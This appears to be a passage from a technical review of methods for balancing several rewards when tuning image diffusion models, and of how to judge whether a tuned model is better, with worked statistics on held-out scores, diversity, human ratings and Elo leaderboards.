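A diffusion step usually includes some randomness, so each copy defines a range of possible next images with a mean μ and a variance σ². Diffusion Blend assumes that the copies have the same variance. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, remove this restriction. They multiply the copies' probability distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, which gives

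1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂²

μ = σ² · (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + w₂μ₂/σ₂²)

Suppose two copies have equal weights, means of 0 and 1, and variances of 1 and 4. The combined variance is 1.6, and the combined mean is 0.2 because the copy with the lower variance counts for more. If the variances were equal, the mean would be 0.5, as in Diffusion Blend.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this combination is exact, but only for a training objective they define themselves. This objective scores each step by the average reward that would follow if the base model finished the image, which is the same quantity Cheng and colleagues use as an approximation. Their objective therefore includes the approximation, and the proof doesn't show that the result is closer to p*. The proof also assumes that each copy is already optimal for its own reward. DeRaDiff, another 2026 method, uses the same sampling procedure with a different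 justification.

In a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two copies had different variances. At equal weights, the method scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for a soup of the same copies. When ImageReward had a weight of 0.8, both scored 0.65 on it and the soup was only 0.14 points lower on VILA, so soups don't always fail badly. The method took 10.14 seconds per image and the soup took 5.08.

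The comparison did not include separately trained models or Diffusion Blend. Its scores also can't be compared with those in Cheng and colleagues' table, because the untuned model's ImageReward was 0.22 in this comparison and −0.22 in their table.

### Giving the weights to the model as an input

The methods that combine tuned copies all require one copy per reward. ParetoSlider instead trains one model that receives the desired reward weights along with the prompt. A small network turns these weights into a signal that adjusts the generator's layers in every block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in some blocks of FLUX.1 Kontext. The signal starts close to zero, so it hardly changes the model at the start of training.

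For each prompt, the training program picks random weights for the rewards, generates a group of images with those weights, and scores every image on every reward. It standardises each reward separately within the group, calculates a loss for each one, and adds the losses using the chosen weights. The program also includes the extremes, where one reward has all the weight, because random draws would almost never produce them exactly.

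Standardising each reward first prevents the one with the widest range from dominating, but it can also magnify trivial differences, as in GRPO.

Golan and colleagues tested ParetoSlider on balancing photorealism against sketch style in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and on balancing following edit instructions against preserving the original image in FLUX.1 Kontext. They compared it with five separately trained models and with a language model that rewrote the prompts to emphasise one aim or the other. The editing test also included two kinds of guidance, one for the instruction and one for the original image.

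They summarised each method's frontier by its hypervolume. With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the area of all score combinations that at least one of the method's settings equals or beats. One setting that scores 0.8 on both covers an area of 0.64, while two lopsided settings, at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), together cover 0.45.

| Method | Photorealism and sketch | Image editing |
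|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 0.574 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.827 | 0.459 |
| Five separately trained models | 0.435 | 0.516 |
| Guidance for the instruction | — | 0.561 |
| Guidance for the original image | — | 0.395 |

ParetoSlider comes first in both tests, but simpler methods come close. Asking for a sketch in the prompt gave most of the same range in text-to-image generation. In editing, the ordinary guidance scale covered only 0.013 less area. It was tested at four settings and ParetoSlider at five, and an extra setting can increase the area but never reduce it.

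The poor result of the separately trained models is surprising, since a model that learns only one balance should do at least as well as one that learns them all. Golan and colleagues say these models tended to collapse towards the dominant reward. This suggests that the baseline was badly balanced, so the comparison doesn't prove that ParetoSlider does better than careful retraining. ParetoSlider did save training time, because each of the five models trained for as many epochs as ParetoSlider's single run.

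The evaluation is stronger than Diffusion Blend's because it mostly used different scores from those in the main training. The exception is the CLIP score, which measured photorealism but had also been a reward in a short first round of tuning. Neither test traded off human preference against the CLIP score, and neither included soups or Diffusion Blend. Golan and colleagues also warn that one bad reward can distort the whole range of balances. If the sketch reward responds to greyscale images, for example, moving the control towards "sketch" may only remove the colour.

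### Costs and results compared

| Method | Models to train | Extra cost per image | Balances available | Compared with retraining for each balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | None | None where the generator already uses guidance | Prompt match against realism and variety | Slightly ahead of weak separately trained models in one editing test |
| Rewarded soup | One per reward | None | Any weights | 24% to 65% of the gain |
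| Diffusion Blend | One per reward | About 100% with two rewards | Any weights | 92% to 100% of the gain |
| Diffusion Blend, one random copy per step | One per reward | About 3% | Any weights | 90% to 96% of the gain |
| Step-level combination | One per reward | About 100% with two rewards | Any weights, even if the copies' variances differ | Not tested |
| ParetoSlider | One | Negligible | Any weights on the rewards used in training | Ahead of weak separately trained models |

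All the methods except guidance aim for a weighted sum of rewards, so they may not reach every point on the Pareto frontier, even if they accept any weights.

For a developer who already has two moderately tuned copies of a model, the random version of Diffusion Blend is the best method to try first. It adds almost no computation per image, and its results came close to those of retraining. ParetoSlider makes more sense for a new project with several rewards, because it avoids storing a copy of the model for each one. In either case, the developer should test the control at several settings, including the extremes, where a single reward has the most influence.

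### Style controls in Krea 2

Krea 2, a released model, lets users vary the strength of each style reference image continuously and mix several styles in chosen proportions, according to its developers. Lee and colleagues trained this system on top of the base model with a self-supervised method, followed by preference optimisation. A common failure was copying objects from the reference image along with its style. The developers publish no measurements of how well the controls work.

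Even with these controls, users can't change the balance between the rewards used in training. The last stage of Krea 2's training combined four rewards, for aesthetics, prompt-following, legible text and freedom from structural defects. The design suits Krea's argument against averaging people's tastes, because many users want different styles, but few would want to give up correct hands.

Krea 2 also keeps the guidance scale as an optional control. Lee and colleagues switched guidance off during reinforcement learning and report that the unguided images soon came much closer to guided ones. Users can still turn guidance on to improve the images further. A developer who tunes a model this way should choose the guidance scale again afterwards, because a scale that suited the base model may be too strong for the tuned one.

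## Judging whether the tuned model is better

The guidance scale can also distort a comparison between a tuned model and its base model. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance switched off in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. Without guidance, the base model makes varied but poor pictures, and tuning improved them greatly. When they repeated the training with guidance on, the base model's pictures were already much better, and tuning mostly added a little background detail. Comparing a tuned model with an unguided base model may therefore credit tuning with an improvement that guidance alone would have produced. A fair test uses the best guidance scale for each model and the same prompts for both.

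### Keeping some scores out of the tuning

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of held-out evaluation in *Reward Score Matching*. They tuned the same generator on GenEval and raised its score on prompts not used in training from 0.63 to 0.97. They then scored the pictures with CLIP and PickScore, which they had not used as rewards. The CLIP score rose from 0.289 to 0.316, but PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28.

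Lee and colleagues cite the rise in CLIP score as evidence that the GenEval gain is not reward hacking. That is reasonable as far as prompt match goes, since an object detector and CLIP both measured an improvement. They call the fall in PickScore modest and attribute it to GenEval, which gives higher scores to simple pictures that its detector can easily recognise. But if the published scores use the same scale as PickScore's training formula, a drop of 0.39 means people would prefer the base model's picture about 60% of the time. The tuned model is probably better for diagrams and worse for pictures that people want to look at.

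Lee and colleagues also published the result for each kind of GenEval prompt. Positioning rose from 0.24 to 0.98 and counting from 0.50 to 0.98, and no category fell, so the average does not hide a loss. But the base model's figures come from another paper. Lee and colleagues also had no saved copies of the rival model, so they could not compare pictures directly. They acknowledge that their checks don't show that the method resists faulty rewards.

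A score stops being held out once it influences the tuning in any way. If a developer uses HPSv3 to choose which saved version to release, that version's HPSv3 score will be high partly by luck. The same applies to a score used to set the strength of a penalty, as the aesthetic score and ImageReward were in GARDO.

The reward also needs to be measured again after training. McAllister and colleagues calculated every published score from saved versions of the model and ignored the rewards recorded during training, because training adds extra randomness to the sampling, which can bias those rewards. They also drew new prompts and starting noise for each version.

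### Scores with a common ancestor

PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score all build on CLIP. When McAllister and colleagues tuned on a reward that included PickScore, the held-out HPSv2 score followed almost the same curve as PickScore, and scores from two versions of CLIP followed a broadly similar one. All four scores rose, but because they are related, they provided much less evidence of improvement than four independent metrics would have.

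Averaging several scores helps less when their errors are correlated. If k scores have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent scores. With a correlation of 0.8, three scores are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent scores. Nobody has measured this correlation for tuned generators, but it could easily be high, because tuning pushes the generator toward pictures that one of the scoring networks overrates.

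Disagreement between related scores is more informative. PickScore started as a copy of CLIP, so when the CLIP score rises and PickScore falls, as in Lee and colleagues' test, the cause is probably something PickScore learned from people's choices.

Preference models can also make the same error when they are built on different networks. Mannering and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, for an attractive face. They then gave a blurred copy of the picture to GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, and prompted it for an unattractive face. The older model's picture had visible artefacts but scored higher on all four preference models they tried: 20.52 against 20.03 on PickScore, 0.30 against 0.26 on HPSv2.1, 9.23 against 7.55 on MPS and 0.79 against 0.51 on ImageReward. ImageReward builds on BLIP, so a flaw in CLIP cannot explain all four results. However, all four models were trained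 on people's choices between pictures. This is one pair chosen as an illustration, but it shows why a second preference model is a poor check on the first, even when its network is different.

Benchmarks that check specific facts about a picture are more independent. Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench because earlier benchmarks covered few kinds of detail and gave scores only for broad categories. UniGenBench has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the resulting pictures on 27 criteria under 10 headings, including facial expressions, negation and whether a pronoun refers to the right character. This detail is useful because a tuned model can improve on average but get worse on one of these criteria.

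| Reward used in tuning | Weak check | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPSv2 or MPS | Each other, the CLIP score, the aesthetic score | GenEval or UniGenBench for content; people for appearance |
| An object detector | Another benchmark that uses a detector | A preference model; people |
| A vision-language model's answers | A benchmark judged by a related model | A detector for content; people |

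The last row applies to McAllister and colleagues' second reward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether the picture matches its caption. HPSv3 builds on an earlier Qwen model, so it would be a less independent check on that reward than on PickScore. None of these scores replaces a test for distorted bodies and objects, since HPSv2 and the aesthetic score hardly detect such distortions.

### Measuring diversity

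Diversity needs its own measurement because every score in the table rates one picture at a time. A common choice is DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. McAllister and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They took 3,200 prompts from HPD v2 and generated four pictures from each, with different starting noise.
2. DreamSim turned each picture into an embedding, which they rescaled to length 1.
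3. For two pictures from the same prompt, with embeddings a and b, they calculated the squared distance ‖a − b‖². This equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so it is 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for embeddings at right angles.
4. Four pictures form six pairs. They averaged the distance over all six pairs and all the prompts.

Suppose the six distances for one prompt are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The diversity for that prompt is 0.6, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.7. If tuning raises the average cosine to 0.85, diversity falls to 0.3.

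This measures diversity only within a single prompt. A generator that gives every person the same face can still vary the pose and background, so the distances between its pictures may hardly change. To find this loss, a developer needs to use prompts that differ in one respect, such as the person's age or the painting's style, and compare the distances between the resulting pictures with the base model's. The measures of faces, style and tone that Chen and colleagues applied to FLUX.1-dev follow this approach.

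High diversity is not always good, because pictures that ignore the prompt or contain random faults also differ from each other. Unguided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, combined high diversity with poor quality. Removing bad pictures reduces diversity somewhat, so a diversity score means little without a measure of prompt match.

All three rewards reduced diversity in McAllister and colleagues' runs. PickScore reduced it fastest, and the question about the caption reduced it most slowly. Combining these two rewards gave the best results on held-out prompt match and on HPSv2.

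### Comparing models at the same reward

A model that has barely changed will usually keep its diversity and its held-out scores. If it is compared with a heavily tuned model, its tuning method may seem to prevent damage when it has only changed the model less. Comparing the two after the same number of steps does not solve this, because methods learn at very different speeds.

McAllister and colleagues' method makes two slightly different pictures from the same starting noise and moves the generator towards the one with the higher reward. After 70 rounds of training, the method reached about the same combined reward as Flow-GRPO did after 830. Flow-GRPO would therefore seem to preserve diversity better if the two were compared after the same number of rounds, but at equal reward they had lost diversity at about the same rate.

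To make this comparison, a developer saves versions of both models throughout training and plots each held-out score against the reward. Suppose model A finishes with a PickScore (the reward) of 22.6 and a GenEval score (held out) of 0.68, while model B finishes at 22.9 and 0.61. An earlier version of B had a PickScore of 22.5 and a GenEval score of 0.69. A straight line between B's two versions gives a GenEval score of 0.67 at a PickScore of 22.6, almost the same as A's. Most of the 0.07 gap between the final GenEval scores therefore came from training B to a higher PickScore.

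Matching two models on reward makes no sense if they learned from different rewards, but one can match them on another measure. McAllister and colleagues compared tuning with guidance at equal diversity and judged by eye that the tuned model's pictures had more detail.

Results from a single saved version can also be misleading. Flow-GRPO's pictures had strong horizontal stripes at round 830 that were gone by round 835. A developer should test several neighbouring versions, and repeat the training from a different random start if the budget allows. Lee and colleagues averaged three runs in the cases where results varied most between starts.

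### Asking people

A single question about which picture is better can't show what a model gained or lost. Three questions separate the possibilities:

- Which picture shows more of what the prompt asks for?
- Which picture is better made, leaving the prompt aside?
- Which picture would you choose?

If a model wins on the second and third questions but loses on the first, its pictures look better but match the prompt less well, and most raters still prefer them. That may suit an app for portraits but not one for textbook illustrations. The wording of a single question can also change the result, as the study of attractive faces found when it asked about fidelity and about aesthetic preference. Giving each question to different raters stops one answer from influencing the next. The test should also hide the models' names, shuffle the pictures' positions and allow ties.

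The result then needs a margin of error. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the tuned model wins 55% of 300 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 49% to 61%, so the two models may be equally good. If it wins 60% of 30 comparisons, the interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so it could be clearly worse than the original. For an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes 50%, a developer needs about 780 comparisons if the true win rate is 55%, or about 195 if it is 60%.

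By this standard, several published results are weaker than they look. Han and colleagues compared methods on 30 prompts. With one independent comparison per prompt, a method would have to win at least 21 to rule out an even split. Ba and colleagues' annotators preferred the model tuned on the ICT score to its base model 56.2% of the time on 300 prompts. If those were 300 independent comparisons, the interval would be about 51% to 62%, which barely excludes 50%. Their 70.9% result for the model tuned on visual quality is much stronger evidence, with an interval of about 66% to 76%.

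Comparisons are seldom independent, however. A rater who likes vivid colours will tend to choose the more vivid model every time, so 30 answers from that person contain less information than one answer each from 30 people. If each rater makes m comparisons, and two answers from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of comparisons is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten people make 30 comparisons each. Even if the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, the 300 answers give only about as much information as 122 independent ones. The interval around 55% widens to about 46–64%, and the 56.2% result would no longer rule out an even split.

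The same formula applies when several people judge the same pair of pictures. CaPO, for example, won 54.5% of 1,000 votes against SDXL, with five people judging each pair. If two people agree on 65% of such pairs, as HPD v2's annotators did for two similar generators, the correlation between their votes is about 0.3. The 1,000 votes are then equivalent to about 455 independent votes, and the interval is about 50% to 59%. CaPO's lead over SDXL is likely, but much less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent votes.

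Mannering and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each participant's answers, so each person contributed only one number to the test. They also used the Holm method to correct for asking more than one question. Without a correction, the chance of at least one falsely significant result can reach about 14% when there are three questions and no real difference between the models. The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

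### Reading leaderboards

Public arenas collect far more votes than most researchers can afford. On LMArena, as Mannering and colleagues describe it, a user types a prompt, two models each generate a picture, and the user picks one. The site turns these votes into an Elo rating for each model. If one model leads another by d points, the expected share of wins is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A model with a 10-point lead over another is expected to win 51% of the votes between them, rising to 57% at 50 points and 64% at 100, so models in neighbouring places on a leaderboard can differ by an amount few users would notice.

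The vote combines prompt match, quality and taste in one choice. Mannering and colleagues simulated how a preference for attractive faces could affect such a ranking. They used the rankings from their user study to run matches between photographs of real people and generated faces. Both sides started with a rating of 1500, and each result moved the ratings by up to 64 points. They repeated this 10,000 times with the matches in random order.

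One pairing used the less attractive photographs and the more attractive generated faces, and the other used the reverse. The table gives the average final ratings. The attractiveness figures are the participants' own ratings out of 100.

| Pairing | Attractiveness: real, generated | Elo: real | Elo: generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | 34.1, 67.9 | 1438.1 | 1561.9 |
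| More attractive real, less attractive generated | 63.5, 53.7 | 1505.8 | 1494.2 |

The attractive generated faces led by about 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of votes. In the reverse pairing, the photographs led by only 12 points, and that lead came from participants who ranked by aesthetic preference. Among those who ranked by fidelity, the generated faces led by about 3 points.

The gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first pairing and 10 in the second, so the two are not mirror images. If the Elo lead grows linearly with that gap, each point of attractiveness adds about 3.1 Elo points, and generated faces would lead by about 19 at equal attractiveness. Attractiveness would then account for about 105 of the 124 Elo points in the first pairing. Two pairings can't confirm that the relationship is linear, but Mannering and colleagues also varied the gap and found that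 the lead tended to grow with it.

The published standard error of 0.6 points covers only the random order of the matches. Every run used answers from the same 47 people, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

A real arena includes many prompts without faces, which would dilute the effect. If a quarter of the votes concerned faces, and a model won 67% of those and half of the rest, it would win about 54% overall. That would give it a lead of about 30 Elo points without any improvement in fidelity or prompt match. An arena is a good guide to what its voters like, but a developer whose users want something else should run a smaller test with those users' own prompts.

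### A checklist of warning signs

| Sign | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, and the only held-out scores that rise with it are based on CLIP | The scores may share an error | Use a benchmark that checks specific facts, then ask people |
| A preference score rises but GenEval or UniGenBench falls | The pictures look better but leave out requested things | Look at each category and try earlier versions |
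| Prompt match rises but a preference model falls | The pictures may have become plain or easy for a detector | Ask people about visual quality separately |
| DreamSim distance falls within prompts | The generator repeats one composition | Check whether it has removed only bad pictures |
| Prompts for different people or styles give the same look | The reward overrides the request | Test dark, plain or unattractive subjects |
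| A method preserves more diversity but reaches a lower reward | It may only have tuned less | Compare versions at the same reward |
| The gain shrinks when the base model uses guidance | Tuning has mostly replaced guidance | Compare both models at their best scales |
| A fault appears in one saved version and not in the next | Training is unstable | Test several neighbouring versions |
| Tuning on PickScore leaves no obvious damage | Han and colleagues warn that a score for the whole picture can hide it | Test text, anatomy and object counts |
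| People prefer the model 55% of the time in a few hundred comparisons | There may be no difference | Add more raters and more prompts |
| The model ranks high in an arena but does poorly on the developer's own prompts | The voters' tastes or prompts differ from the users' | Rely on the test with the users' prompts |
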